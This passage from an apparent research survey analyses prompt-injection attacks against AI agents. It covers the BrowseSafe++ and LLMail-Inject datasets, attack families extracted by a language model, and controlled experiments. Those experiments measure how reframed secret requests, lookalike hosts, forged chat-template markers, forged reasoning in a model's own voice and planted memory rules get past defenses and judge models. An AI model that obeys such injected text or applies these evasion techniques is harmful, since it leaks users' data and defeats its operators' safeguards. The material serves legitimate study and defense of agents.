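$$w_i = (1-\lambda) f_i + \frac{\lambda}{t},$$

where $f_i$ is the observed share, $t$ the number of cells and $\lambda$ a number between 0 and 1. With six goals and $\lambda = 0.5$, data theft has a weight of 0.17 using the BrowseSafe++ share and 0.08 using the public-web share. The sources then differ by a factor of two.

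Even accurate frequencies would not measure harm. An instruction to return random numbers is common and mostly a nuisance, while a rare theft of project files could be very damaging. Frequencies also change when defenses change, because an attacker whose usual method stops working will try another. Frequencies seem most useful for estimating what an agent's users face today, and a poor guide to where to search for new attacks.

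### What observed attacks leave out

BrowseSafe++ allows 24 × 18 × 6 = 2,592 combinations of attack type, placement and goal. Chen and colleagues found 614 of these combinations, or 24 percent, among the real injections. The other cells may be empty for the usual reasons, or because the classifier that collected the pages missed attacks that belong there.

They found 42, 72 and 19 new combinations in the first three quarters of 2026 and conclude that attacks keep diversifying. The evidence for that is weak. A cumulative count can't fall, and the quarter with the most new combinations in 2026 also had the most injections. Continued collection would produce the same pattern if it turned up rare combinations that had existed all along, and so would wrong labels. If 1 percent of the 30,552 distinct injections had one wrong label each, there would be about 300 errors, and many could land in cells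 that should be empty.

A larger gap is that observed attacks are mostly weak. In the BrowseSafe-Adapt experiment, the original injections succeeded on 0.5 to 4 percent of tasks and the adapted ones on 31 to 95 percent. An archive of only observed attacks would therefore make all the tested agents look safe. Real attackers may have had little reason to refine their texts so far, and most of the injections on the public web are fixed strings that site owners copied.

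Training a detector on observed attacks helps only partly. BrowseSafe-Guard, trained on 29,500 of the pairs, blocked 94.5 percent of the pages with original injections while screening pages for an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. After 64 attempts, adapted attacks still succeeded on 84 percent of the tasks, compared with 94 percent without the detector. The search needed 17 attempts on average instead of 10. The detector also blocked 7 percent of clean pages, and the agent's success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 98 to 91 percent.

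## LLMail-Inject and attack families extracted by a language model

LLMail-Inject is a public competition whose entrants refined prompt injections against a working agent, whereas most injections on the public web are fixed strings that nobody seems to have refined this way. GPT-5.4 later sorted the successful attacks into 12 families. These categories come from attacks that people wrote and tested, while most archives use categories chosen in advance.

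### One inbox, many defenses

Microsoft ran LLMail-Inject with researchers from ISTA and ETH Zurich. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), entrants played a stranger who could send one email to a simulated user. The user's assistant could read the inbox and send messages, and the entrant had to make the assistant take a specific action that the user had not requested. Entrants knew which defenses they faced and could adapt to them, but they couldn't read the assistant's replies.

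There were five defenses:

- Prompt Shields, a classifier that reads the incoming text
- TaskTracker, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations
- a language model acting as judge
- Spotlighting, which marks outside text so the model can tell it apart from instructions
- all of these combined

The assistant ran on either Microsoft's Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained with the instruction hierarchy. Each scenario had ten levels, one for each combination of the five defenses and two models. The scenarios differed in how many emails the assistant read, where the attacker's email appeared among them, whether the assistant retrieved it by default, and whether the attack also had to extract data from the inbox.

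In LLMail-Inject, the delivery channel was always email, and the scenario set the attacker's goal. Entrants could vary little except the text's wording, framing and claimed authority. The competition therefore provides little evidence about channels or goals, but good evidence about these properties of the text, which are the hardest to label.

The first round drew 370,724 submissions from 621 people in 224 teams. The published dataset, which also covers a second round, has 208,095 distinct attacks from 839 participants. Even if every distinct attack came from the first round, at least 44 percent of that round's submissions were repeats. The scoring encouraged teams to retry a successful text on the next level, because they earned points for each level they solved, with bonuses for solving it early or solving one that few others had.

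Two teams solved 36 levels and two solved 35. One of the winners, Tsun-Han Chiang, forged the special markers that separate turns in a chat model's input. The judge model could detect the forged markers, so he switched to HTML, which contains many of the same symbols, and also tried other languages and random characters. Other teams imitated the boundaries of a tool's output or wrapped their text in tags that looked like part of the application.

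### From successful attacks to 12 families

GPT-5.4 received successful attacks in batches of ten, along with its current list of techniques, and revised the list after each batch. The final list had 12 families, including authority spoofing.

The dataset also has three coarser labels, which show why a finer list was useful. Damianakis and Psounis relabeled 4,000 of these attacks by how the text is constructed, and matched each coarser label to the constructions in their taxonomy.

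| Label | Constructions it covers |
|---|---|
| Direct instructions | Plain commands, asides to the assistant, commands that impersonate the person making the request |
| Obfuscation | Foreign languages, inserted characters, standard encodings |
| Social engineering | Ordinary-looking mail written for a human reader |

An email that poses as the user and an email that only gives an order both count as direct instructions, so these labels can't be used to test whether false claims of authority work better than plain orders. A family for authority spoofing separates the two, but it doesn't distinguish a forged system notice from a message that poses as the user.

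### The order of the batches

Small batches make rare techniques hard to recognize. If 1 percent of the successful attacks use some unusual technique, a batch of ten contains at least one of them about 10 percent of the time ($1 - 0.99^{10}$), but two or more only 0.4 percent of the time. The model would nearly always have to decide from a single example whether the technique deserves its own family. It may well create one if the example appears in the second batch, when the list of families is short, but by the hundredth batch it can easily fit the example into an existing family.

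Repetition makes this worse. An entrant who found a text that worked probably submitted many variants of it, so a batch taken in submission order could contain ten versions of the same attack.

*From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) describes two safeguards in TnT-LLM, a similar method for building a taxonomy in batches. TnT-LLM first clusters the texts and draws each batch evenly from the clusters, so that common kinds don't crowd out rare ones. It also scores the taxonomy as it goes and stops after three rounds without improvement. The LLMail-Inject researchers report neither safeguard for their 12 families.

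The best evidence on how much the order matters comes from a different subject. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) used a language model to build and repeatedly update a list of features that distinguish the reasoning of two other models. It did this with five random seeds. In the first five updates, many features appeared in only one or two of the runs. After the sixth update, most had appeared in four of the five runs. The final lists had about 18 features each and covered nearly the same themes. An early list therefore depends a lot on which examples came first, but enough further updates can remove much of that dependence.

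### Would a second run give the same list?

Results from customer feedback are less reassuring. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, asked eight models to find the main themes in the same 100 records, ten times for each question. They measured how much the themes changed between two runs with

$$\text{churn} = 1 - \frac{2M}{K_1 + K_2},$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the numbers of themes in the two runs and $M$ is the number that match in meaning. Two lists of 12 attack families with nine in common would have a churn of $1 - 18/24 = 0.25$.

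Average churn ranged from 0.62 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Reading the records in batches didn't reduce churn. With 1,000 records, Claude Opus 4.8 had a churn of 0.77 when it read them all at once and 0.84 when it read ten batches of 100 and then merged the results.

These figures probably overstate the problem for attack families. Answers were limited to the top few themes, so a small change in ranking could replace one theme with another. A full list of techniques has no such cutoff. Churn also depends on how closely two names must match. For Claude Fable 5, churn on 100 records was 0.36 with the loosest matching rule and 0.81 with the strictest.

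The two studies suggest that a second run would probably find the largest families again, while some of the smaller ones would change. Authority spoofing seems likely to reappear. Mao and colleagues, using different agents and a different method, also found a common family for claimed authorization. Language models may already know the category from security writing, though, so two models could both list it without having learned it from the attacks.

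Rerunning the extraction with the batches shuffled would resolve most of this uncertainty, and it would take little compute compared with running the attacks. A family that appears in nine of ten runs deserves more trust than one that appears in three.

Freezing the list of themes removes much of the variation between runs, but any mistake in the list is then repeated in every run. Bagal and colleagues also tested an agent, apparently their own product, that looked up stored themes and stored labels for every record. Its churn was 0.10 on the 1,000 records with Claude Opus 4.8, and whenever a theme appeared in two runs, its count was identical. But they didn't rebuild the taxonomy between runs, and they acknowledge that doing so could bring the instability back.

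### Overlapping families

Attackers often combine techniques, so the families can overlap, as Rainbow Teaming's styles do. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) sorted injections that job applicants put in real résumés. About 60 percent combined several techniques, and about 28 percent were single, simple instructions. In one LLMail-Inject example, Damianakis and Psounis find text addressed to the reader, a deadline, an appeal to sympathy and an offered reward.

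A forged system notice, written in French, might threaten to close the user's account by noon. It would claim authority, switch language and apply time pressure. If the list has a family for each, a labeler has to choose one, and two labelers may choose differently. Recording a yes or no for every family avoids the choice, but 12 such labels allow 4,096 combinations, far too many to use as archive cells.

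*Agent Against Agent* (2026) reduces this overlap in its library of attack strategies. Each entry must include a few sentences on how its basic mechanism differs from that of each similar strategy, and a list of the conditions under which the strategy fails. Definitions like these would make the 12 families easier for a person or a model to apply.

Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, provide a useful benchmark for how well labelers agree. They used TnT-LLM, in 20 batches, to rebuild eight taxonomies that software engineering researchers had made by hand. Three language models scored both versions on a five-point scale for qualities such as clarity and lack of overlap, and the generated taxonomies averaged only 0.02 points higher. Two human evaluators also scored a sample, and the models agreed with them about as well as the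 two agreed with each other.

The same three models also labeled the underlying data with each taxonomy. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.59 for the human taxonomies and between 0.57 and 0.65 for the generated ones, depending on which model had built them. So a list extracted by a language model can be about as usable as one made by experts, but neither gives very consistent labels. Agreement was higher for taxonomies that the judges rated as having less overlap.

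Attack families may do worse than this, because Nakashima and colleagues left out every study that gave an item more than one category, and prompt injections normally fit more than one. They also told the method how many categories to produce.

### Writing new attacks, and clustering the old ones

LLMail-Inject also reuses the families to generate new attacks. Successful attacks would not show that the categories are sound, because a list that contained the same trick under two names could work just as well. To separate the value of the families from the skill of the model writing the attacks, the same model would also have to write attacks without the list.

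A better test of the categories would be to have the attacker model write 20 attacks for each of the 12 families, then have a labeler who hasn't seen the instructions sort all 240. If the labeler put 180 in the family they were written for, the labels would match 75 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent by chance. The errors would show which families get confused with each other and how often a prescribed label for authority spoofing is wrong.

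The researchers separately clustered the corpus by its text. These clusters can check the families only where similar techniques produce similar texts. Nakashima and colleagues' other method, CLIMB, clusters items by their embeddings, then has a language model name the groups. It came close to the human taxonomy when the categories followed the subject of the text, as with topics in software bug reports. It did much worse when the categories depended on something a reader had to infer, such as the cause of an error. Over all datasets, it scored almost a point below the human taxonomies, but it was 15 to 40 times faster than TnT-LLM and 8 to 49 times cheaper.

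On that evidence, clustering would probably find forged chat markers and foreign-language attacks, which look distinctive. It would have more trouble with authority spoofing in ordinary prose, as ToxSearch-S probably would, because two emails that make the same request look alike even when they claim different authorities. So a mismatch between the clusters and the families wouldn't show that the families are wrong.

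### Categories from data or categories set by hand

The main argument for extracting categories from the attacks is that they fit, whereas categories brought in from elsewhere may not. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) used the same corpus to test a defense and kept only English attacks that contained the word "system", to capture attempts to leak the system prompt. GPT-3.5-turbo then sorted them into jailbreak, system leak, task override, encoding manipulation and prompt confusion. But entrants were trying to make an assistant take an action, so many of the attacks that mention a system were probably forged system notices. None of the five categories describes those, and a person who had read a hundred of the emails first would likely have added one that did.

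Extraction can also pick up techniques that a designer wouldn't have thought of, such as using HTML to get the effect of forged chat markers past a judge.

The main argument against the list is that its 12 families come only from attacks that worked against particular defenses on two small models from 2024. A technique that failed there might succeed against a different agent. The list also doesn't show how often each technique fails. If the model is given only the successes, a family with 30 successes in 30 attempts looks as important as one with 30 successes in 30,000. Since the dataset includes the failed submissions, someone could label a sample of those too and estimate a success rate for each family.

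Categories based on successful attacks also go out of date quickly. For the second round, Microsoft added a blocklist designed to stop the first round's successful submissions and paraphrases of them. It also cleaned the input, updated two of the classifiers and rewrote the judge's prompt. A list of categories made only from first-round successes would mostly have described attacks the new defenses were built to block.

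For quality-diversity search, the larger problem is that an extracted list has no empty categories. Every family exists because at least one attack belongs to it, so the corpus covers all 12 families by construction and the coverage figure is uninformative. A list made in advance can reveal gaps. The résumé study used an existing taxonomy and found no injections made by automated optimization, which typically look like strings of nonsense. A list extracted from the same résumés would not have included that category, so nobody would have noticed the gap.

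The two approaches could be combined for a descriptor such as claimed authority. The successful attacks are evidence that authority spoofing belongs in the archive, and the instruction hierarchy already ranks the sources an attacker could claim to be. A designer can therefore list provider, operator, user, tool and no claim as values before anyone writes an attack, and leave any of them empty until an attack fills it. Framing has no such list, so the extracted families are a more useful starting point there.

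## Experiments that vary claimed authority or framing and hold the rest fixed

A property of an attack should be an archive axis if changing it alone changes how often the attack works or which defense stops it. The successful LLMail-Inject emails can't show whether claimed authority or framing meets this test, because any two of them usually differ in several ways. Controlled experiments give better evidence because they send the same request through the same channel and vary only how the surrounding text presents it.

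### Arguing for a disclosure, or making it look routine

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, built an agent that summarizes a web page while holding a made-up secret. Its policy allowed it to send the secret only to one trusted host and forbade it from revealing the secret to the user. The attacker controlled only the page and always wanted the secret to leak. An attack succeeded if the agent kept the secret after reading a clean page and leaked it after reading the attacked one. The table gives success rates in percent, from 20 such pairs for each class and model.

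| Attack class | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Instruction hidden in the page's code | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planted search results | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake document policy in a footer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instruction spread over several steps | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claim that a newer policy applies | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitated tool output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoded instruction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
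| Social engineering | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering the choice of tool | 75 | 100 | 0 |
| All classes | 19.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Some of the ten classes describe placement, some claimed authority and some framing, so they don't form a single axis. The two policy claims are the closest to a forged operator notice, and they fooled only the smallest model, in only one of the two versions.

The last class presents sending the secret as an ordinary step in handling the page, without arguing for disclosure. Rahman and Kim expanded it into seven reframings and tested them alongside a version without reframing. Five present the secret as a required part of a legitimate call, for example as a configuration value. These five succeeded 0, 0, 10, 100 and 100 percent of the time on GPT-4o and, in the same order, 85, 50, 65, 100 and 0 percent of the time on GPT-4o mini. The other two give the attacker's destination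 a name that resembles the trusted host. They succeeded 40 and 70 percent of the time on GPT-4o, and both succeeded 100 percent of the time on GPT-4o mini.

GPT-4o refused all ten classes when they were worded openly but obeyed some reframings every time, although the channel and the goal were the same. GPT-4o mini's training on the instruction hierarchy did not protect it from reframed requests.

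To find out why, Rahman and Kim removed the confidentiality policy. The openly worded attacks still failed on GPT-4o, and the success rate of the reframed ones rose only from 31.9 to 38.1 percent, which is within the variation between runs. If the reframings had worked by overriding the policy, removing it should have made a larger difference. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model mistakes the reframed instruction for part of its task.

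The lookalike destinations also involve a claim of authority, but it concerns the recipient rather than the author of the text. None of the five candidate axes records this, so an archive would have to store it under framing or leave it out.

### The same framing in other words

Each reframing was a single fixed page, so its success rate partly reflects its wording. Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of each of the two strongest reframings and ran each paraphrase ten times on GPT-4o. For one reframing, the paraphrases' success rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with a mean of 52. For the other, whose original page had scored 100 percent, they ranged from 0 to 70 percent, with a mean of 14. The baselines have a similar problem. GPT-4o mini leaked every time in the tool-steering class but never on the version without reframing, probably because the two pages differ in wording.

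An archive handles this variation reasonably well because it keeps the best attack in each cell. For the first reframing, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one of three randomly chosen paraphrases leaks the secret. But the best of 20 attempts will usually beat the best of three, so a comparison between framings is fair only if the search has tried each about equally often.

The most tightly controlled test kept one effective page and changed only the label of the field meant for the secret and a one-clause justification. The attack worked in 10 of 10 trials when the secret was presented as a check value, 10 of 40 when it was presented as an arbitrary identifier, and 0 of 20 when it was presented as a credential. This is good evidence that framing matters by itself. The rest of the page also matters. When Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new framings on fresh pages, including similar identifiers,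 none leaked the secret in 130 trials. This fits Rainbow Teaming's finding that rewriting a working attack is more effective than starting from scratch.

### Defenses that depend on framing

SecAlign trains a model to ignore instructions in text marked as data. On an agent built with Llama 3.1 8B, the reframed attacks succeeded 21.2 percent of the time without a defense and 32.5 percent with SecAlign, a difference that may be noise. To check that SecAlign was working, Rahman and Kim used a standard injection that openly orders the model to print a fixed phrase. The undefended model obeyed in all 20 trials and the SecAlign model in none. A defender who tested only the open command would have thought the agent was safe. The two attacks differ in goal as well as framing, so the comparison is not fully controlled.

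The success of the reframings also depended on the wording of the policy. A policy that forbade disclosing the secret in any form cut their success rate on GPT-4o from 31.9 percent to zero. Under a policy that listed the forbidden behaviors without this general clause, the rate was 48.8 percent. GPT-4o mini, when asked only to judge whether a page tried to extract a secret, flagged all 80 reframed pages and no clean ones. The separate judge therefore detected these attacks more reliably than the acting model resisted them, much as in BrowseSafe++, although the judge here was told what kind of attack to look for.

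A rule that blocks posts to any host except the trusted one stops this kind of theft whatever the framing. With this rule in place, framing would be a useless axis for attacks that send data out, because every cell would contain only failures. Framing would still matter for goals that the rule doesn't cover.

### Posing as the user in ordinary prose

Debenedetti and colleagues compared four generic injection templates on GPT-4o in AgentDojo. A short to-do note succeeded in 3.7 percent of cases, an order to ignore previous instructions in 5.4 percent, and a more emphatic order from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark, in 5.7 percent. The fourth template poses as the user and asks the agent to do the attacker's task before the original one. The paper's table of templates lists its success rate as 57.7 percent, but the rest of the paper implies 47.7 percent. The lower figure is probably right,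 since choosing the best of the four templates for each task gave only 57.6 percent.

The template that posed as the user was thus at least eight times as effective as any of the others. But it is also longer and more polite, addresses the model by name, and promises that the original task will still get done. The comparison shows that the choice of template matters a great deal, but it can't show that the claimed identity caused the difference.

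A second experiment changed only the names in the winning template.

| Names in the message | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither the user nor the model | 45.8% |
| Correct user | 46.1% |
| Correct model | 44.8% |
| Both correct | 47.7% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% |

Correct names had no measurable effect, given a margin of error of about four points with 629 cases per row, but a wrong name halved the success rate. The agent's system prompt contained the user's real name, so the model could detect a mismatch. All six versions claim to come from the user, so an axis for claimed authority would put them in the same cell, although some succeed twice as often as others.

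*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* varied the claimed source more widely. It put one fixed command, to upload a file of secrets, into 212 wrappers. Some stated in plain words who was speaking, some used other models' chat formatting, and 30 made no claim. In 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b, the researchers also measured Userness, the probability (according to their probe) that the model represents the command as the user's text. Success rose from 2 percent in the group of trials with the lowest Userness to 70 percent in the highest. The fitted relationship was

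$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,d_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,d_{\text{tool}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $U$ is Userness, and $d_{\text{user}}$ or $d_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if the wrapper names that source. Both are 0 for a wrapper that names the assistant. At a Userness of 0.2, the formula gives a 47 percent chance of success for a wrapper that names the user, 28 percent for the assistant and 17 percent for a tool. The full effect of the claim is probably larger, because naming the user also tends to raise Userness. This is the best evidence that identity matters when the command stays the same. But the formula pools plain statements with chat formatting, so it doesn't show which way of making the claim works better.

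A test in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compared text that invoked the document's owner with text presented as a system notice. The first succeeded in 50 percent of samples and the second in 4 percent. The result is too weak to rank the two identities because the target model had only 1.5 billion parameters, each figure comes from 24 samples, and the system notice was also urgent and asked for secrecy.

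### Forged chat formatting

One LLMail-Inject winner forged the turn markers of a chat template, the format in which a model receives a conversation. An attacker can write these markers into a tool result so that the text after them looks like a new message from the system or the user. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) compared injections that use forged markers with plain-text injections on six open models, using AgentDojo and InjecAgent. They sent either a single instruction or an invented seven-turn conversation in which the user asks for the attacker's action and the assistant agrees. The table shows success rates averaged over the six models.

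| Benchmark and content | Plain text | Forged chat format |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, single instruction | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| InjecAgent, invented conversation | 7.7% | 52.3% |
| AgentDojo, single instruction | 5.2% | 32.1% |
| AgentDojo, invented conversation | 20.0% | 39.0% |

The rows for single instructions change both the claimed source and the formatting, because the plain version claims no source while the forged version uses a system message followed by a user message. The invented conversations are a better test because the plain version already labels each turn with a role in ordinary words, so both versions impersonate the same speakers and differ only in formatting. In this comparison, forged formatting raised attack success almost sevenfold on InjecAgent and doubled it on AgentDojo.

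The effect of framing is less consistent across benchmarks. In plain text, the persuasive conversation did about half as well as the single instruction on InjecAgent and about four times as well on AgentDojo.

Whether persuasive prose or forged markers are the greater concern also depends on the defense. Chang and colleagues tested two detectors on Qwen-3 and Grok-3. Both lowered attack success overall, but the invented conversation got through more often in plain text than with forged markers, probably because the detectors react to the markers. Under three defenses based on prompting, such as repeating the user's request, forged attacks still succeeded more often than a plain-text instruction did with no defense.

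### The same characters with and without their special status

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, normally turns a chat-template marker into one reserved token that the model has learned to treat as the boundary between turns. It can also split the same characters into ordinary tokens, as it does with any other text. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares these two versions on InjecAgent, along with a third that writes the role labels in plain words. All three versions claim to be a system message. The table shows success rates for attacks that call a harmful tool, with 400 cases per model.

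| Model | Reserved tokens | Same characters, ordinary tokens | Role labels in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

Breaking up the markers also makes the text a few tokens longer, but adding the same number of tokens elsewhere changed success by at most 1.7 points, so length doesn't explain the difference. Reserved tokens worked best on every model. Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.5 were more vulnerable to the imitated markers than to plain words, while Llama-3.1-8B and Seed-OSS-36B were more vulnerable to plain words. Reserved tokens also beat ordinary ones on AgentDojo's longer tasks, by about 10 points on Qwen3-8B, much as on InjecAgent, and by 7 points on Qwen3-32B, compared with 18 on InjecAgent.

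A common tokenizer setting converts reserved markers in tool results to ordinary tokens. This does nothing against a claim made in prose, and it gives only partial protection against forged markers. Of the 67 tokenizer configurations behind the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, 33 leave some of the markers used for tool results untouched. When Zhan and colleagues let an attacker search for alternative spellings, the attack success rate came within 2 to 12 points of the rate without the defense.

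### User, system or the model itself

Zhan and colleagues also varied the claimed sender of the forged turn. On Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the advantage of reserved over ordinary tokens stayed within three points when they changed the sender from the system to the user. They conclude that on these models the advantage depends on the turn boundary and not on the role. Similar advantages can come with different success rates, so this is only indirect evidence that the claimed identity doesn't matter on these models.

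On GLM-4.5, forged system and user messages both succeeded about 70 percent of the time when they used reserved tokens. When the same characters were encoded as ordinary tokens, forged user messages succeeded 35.8 percent of the time and forged system messages 11.4 percent. The claimed identity therefore mattered only without reserved tokens, and there the user role was more effective even though it ranks lower in the instruction hierarchy.

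Rank does seem to matter when the attacker's text actually has the claimed role. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) tested chatbot plugins for websites by placing the attacker's message in different roles. For one of the attacker's goals, messages in the system role succeeded about 60 percent of the time and messages in the assistant role about 30 percent. The user role was the least effective across all the goals. A forged system message and a real message in the system role can therefore have quite different effects, and an archive should list them as separate attacks.

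Attackers can also pose as the model. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, an agent summarized a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. A command written to look like the user's worked 0 to 2 percent of the time on five models, including three versions of GPT-5, and 26 percent of the time on gpt-oss-20b. Adding invented reasoning in the model's own style raised success to 56 to 70 percent on all six models.

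The same study tested the effects of style and argument separately in jailbreaks that used forged reasoning. Removing the model's own style from the forged reasoning while keeping the argument cut the success rate from 61 to 10 percent. Replacing a plausible argument with an absurd one while keeping the style cut it only from 63 to 60 percent.

Style and markers can also reinforce each other. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), MiniMax-M2.5 carried out two harmful coding tasks in 42 and 50 percent of runs when the attack text was written in the model's own voice and had forged reasoning markers. Without the markers, the rates were 8 and 10 percent. The same instructions never worked when given as an ordinary injection.

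### Two axes for claimed authority

These experiments support splitting claimed authority into identity (who the attacker pretends to be) and means (how the text makes the claim). Changing the means while keeping the identity fixed produced some of the largest effects and changed which defenses helped. Changing the identity had a smaller and less consistent effect, except when the attacker posed as the model. Damianakis and Psounis make a similar distinction by putting text formatted to look like a more trusted channel in its own class.

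The identity axis should include the model's own reasoning, along with the provider, operator, user, tool and no claim. For means, three categories cover most of these experiments: a statement in prose, an imitated format or voice, and the target's own markers. Code can find the target's markers by matching text, but the other two categories and the identity axis probably need a classifier.

The same forged marker is a reserved token on one server and ordinary text on another, depending on a setting that the attacker can't see. The archive should record how the target encodes markers in tool results, because the same attack text could be stronger or weaker on a different server.

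### Which effects carry over to other models

The broad effects usually hold across models. Forged chat formatting in the target's own template beat plain text on both benchmarks for all six open models that Chang and colleagues tested, although the gain for Grok-2 on InjecAgent was only about one point. Rahman and Kim's reframings beat their openly worded attacks on five of six models. The exception was Mistral 7B, where success moved from 26.0 to 27.5 percent.

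The finer rankings differ between models. One reframing succeeded every time on GPT-4o and never on GPT-4o mini. Using another model's chat template can also make an attack less successful. On InjecAgent, Llama-4 followed 50 percent of plain-text injections but only 14 to 41 percent of those in the other six templates. GLM-4.5 followed 57 percent of injections in its own template and at most 0.3 percent in any other. On AgentDojo, the GPT-oss template raised success against GPT-4o from 6 to 40 percent and lowered it against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 8 to 3 percent.

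Results from a model's API may not carry over to a product. Rahman and Kim tried several of their attacks on ChatGPT and got no leaks in 48 valid trials, although some of the same attacks worked every time on GPT-4o through the API. They couldn't tell whether ChatGPT used a different model, a filter or a stricter system prompt.

Most of these targets are from 2024 or 2025, so the success rates are probably out of date for the newest models. Even for older models, a defender can reuse the axes but has to remeasure each attack's strength on the target.

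## A nine-dimension taxonomy that includes the user's task and the system

Framing and claimed authority are properties of the attacker's text. Whether that text counts as an attack, and which defenses could stop it, also depend on the user's task and what the system can do. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, November 2026) presents a taxonomy from a group at Microsoft, UNSW and ETH Zurich that labels each indirect injection together with the user's task and the system that processes it.

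### Two tests for a dimension

A property becomes a dimension of the taxonomy only if no other dimension already expresses it and changing it would change which defenses apply. The second condition covers what a defense has to observe, where it has to intervene and what it has to assume.

This is narrower than asking whether a property affects an attack's success. In AgentDojo, a message that posed as the user worked half as often when it gave the wrong name, but no defense would have to work differently because of the name. Whether the name is correct would therefore fail the taxonomy's second test, though it might still be worth recording in an archive.

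Nine dimensions passed, each with two categories. Most of the examples in the table concern an assistant that handles email and invoices.

| Dimension | Categories | Example of the second category |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted, trusted | An instruction inside an add-on that the user installed and trusts |
| Fragmentation | Single payload, multi-payload | Two web pages that each contain half of the attack |
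| Presentation visibility | Visible, hidden | Text in an email's metadata, which the mail program doesn't display |
| Instruction interpretability | Directly interpretable, transformation required | A command in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits |
| Conditionality | Unconditional, conditional | A request to forward the invoice only if the user asks to pay it |
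| Agent state modification | Non agent modifying, agent modifying | A rule for the assistant's memory to copy all future invoices to the attacker |
| Topic relation | Off-topic, on-topic | A request to report a lower total than the invoice shows |
| Intended effect | Tool-selection manipulation, content-only manipulation | A request to change the account number in a payment the user ordered |
| Original-task completion | Task disrupting, task preserving | A request to send a report to the user's supervisor and also to the attacker |

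The payload is the attacker's text. Hidden text and encoded text are separate dimensions because a payload can be one without the other. A human reviewer looking at the page would miss a readable instruction in an invisible place, but would see an encoded instruction in plain view and have to decode it.

Conditionality passes the second test because some defenses look for injections by running the agent on a substitute task. If the attack triggers only on a payment request and the substitute task doesn't contain one, the defense misses it. Agent state modification passes because deleting the hostile email doesn't remove a rule the assistant has already stored, and the assistant may later treat that rule as trusted guidance.

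None of the nine dimensions records claimed authority. The source label describes how much the system actually trusts the source, not the authority claimed in the text. The omission is noticeable because the base case in the paper's demonstration is an injected instruction that claims system authority, and removing that claim would change none of the case's nine labels.

Claimed authority would probably pass both tests, at least as a record of how an attacker makes the claim. For instance, re-encoding forged chat markers as ordinary text does nothing against a claim made in prose. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues suggest two possible additions to their list, the medium of the carrier (text, image or audio) and whether an injection spreads between agents, and would admit others that pass the tests.

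### Dimensions that affect each other

Distinct dimensions can still be related, and the researchers describe three cases where this matters for defenses.

An attacker can keep an attack on-topic by making it conditional. If the payload activates only when the user asks about payments, the payment it requests will always seem to fit the conversation.

The source label can change during an attack. If an attacker corrupts a file that the system trusts, or the attacker's rule ends up in the agent's memory, the source becomes trusted and restrictions on untrusted content no longer apply.

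Intended effect and task completion together determine how much a defender can notice. An attack that changes only content and preserves the user's task leaves the expected actions and result unchanged, so checks on either will miss it.

If dimensions are related, some cells of an archive could be impossible to fill, as in several of the other grids. The researchers hand-wrote 512 examples for a single email assistant, one for every combination of the nine labels ($2^9 = 512$). This is good evidence that none of the combinations is contradictory, provided the assistant has persistent memory and can read hidden fields. But the examples describe what each attack is meant to do, and nobody ran them against an agent, so many cells may contain no working attack.

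### One text, several labels

Fragmentation, interpretability and conditionality depend mainly on the payload. Topic relation, intended effect and task completion also depend on the user's task, and intended effect depends on the available tools as well. Source label, visibility and state modification depend on which sources the system trusts, what its users can see, and what it stores.

Suppose an email contains an instruction to send this month's payment to a new account. The table gives its labels under two user requests.

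| Dimension | User asks for next week's meetings | User asks to pay this month's invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Topic relation | Off-topic | On-topic |
| Intended effect | Tool-selection manipulation | Content-only manipulation |
| Original-task completion | Task preserving | Task disrupting |

With the first request, the attacker adds a payment that nobody ordered, and the user still gets the list of meetings. With the second, the payment is expected and only the account is wrong, so the supplier doesn't get paid. A defense that restricts the agent to actions needed for the user's task would stop the first attack and allow the second.

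An attack's text alone therefore doesn't determine its cell. An archive with these axes has to store the user's task with each attack, and a single email tested against several tasks can fill several cells. This raises coverage without adding new text, which is legitimate here because the cells call for different defenses.

Whether there is anything to resist sometimes depends on the context. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a product review with a sentence that reads like an instruction. A translator should translate the sentence, while a model summarizing the review must not let it steer the summary. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) makes the same point about actions, which can be legitimate or a violation depending on who authorized them and for what purpose.

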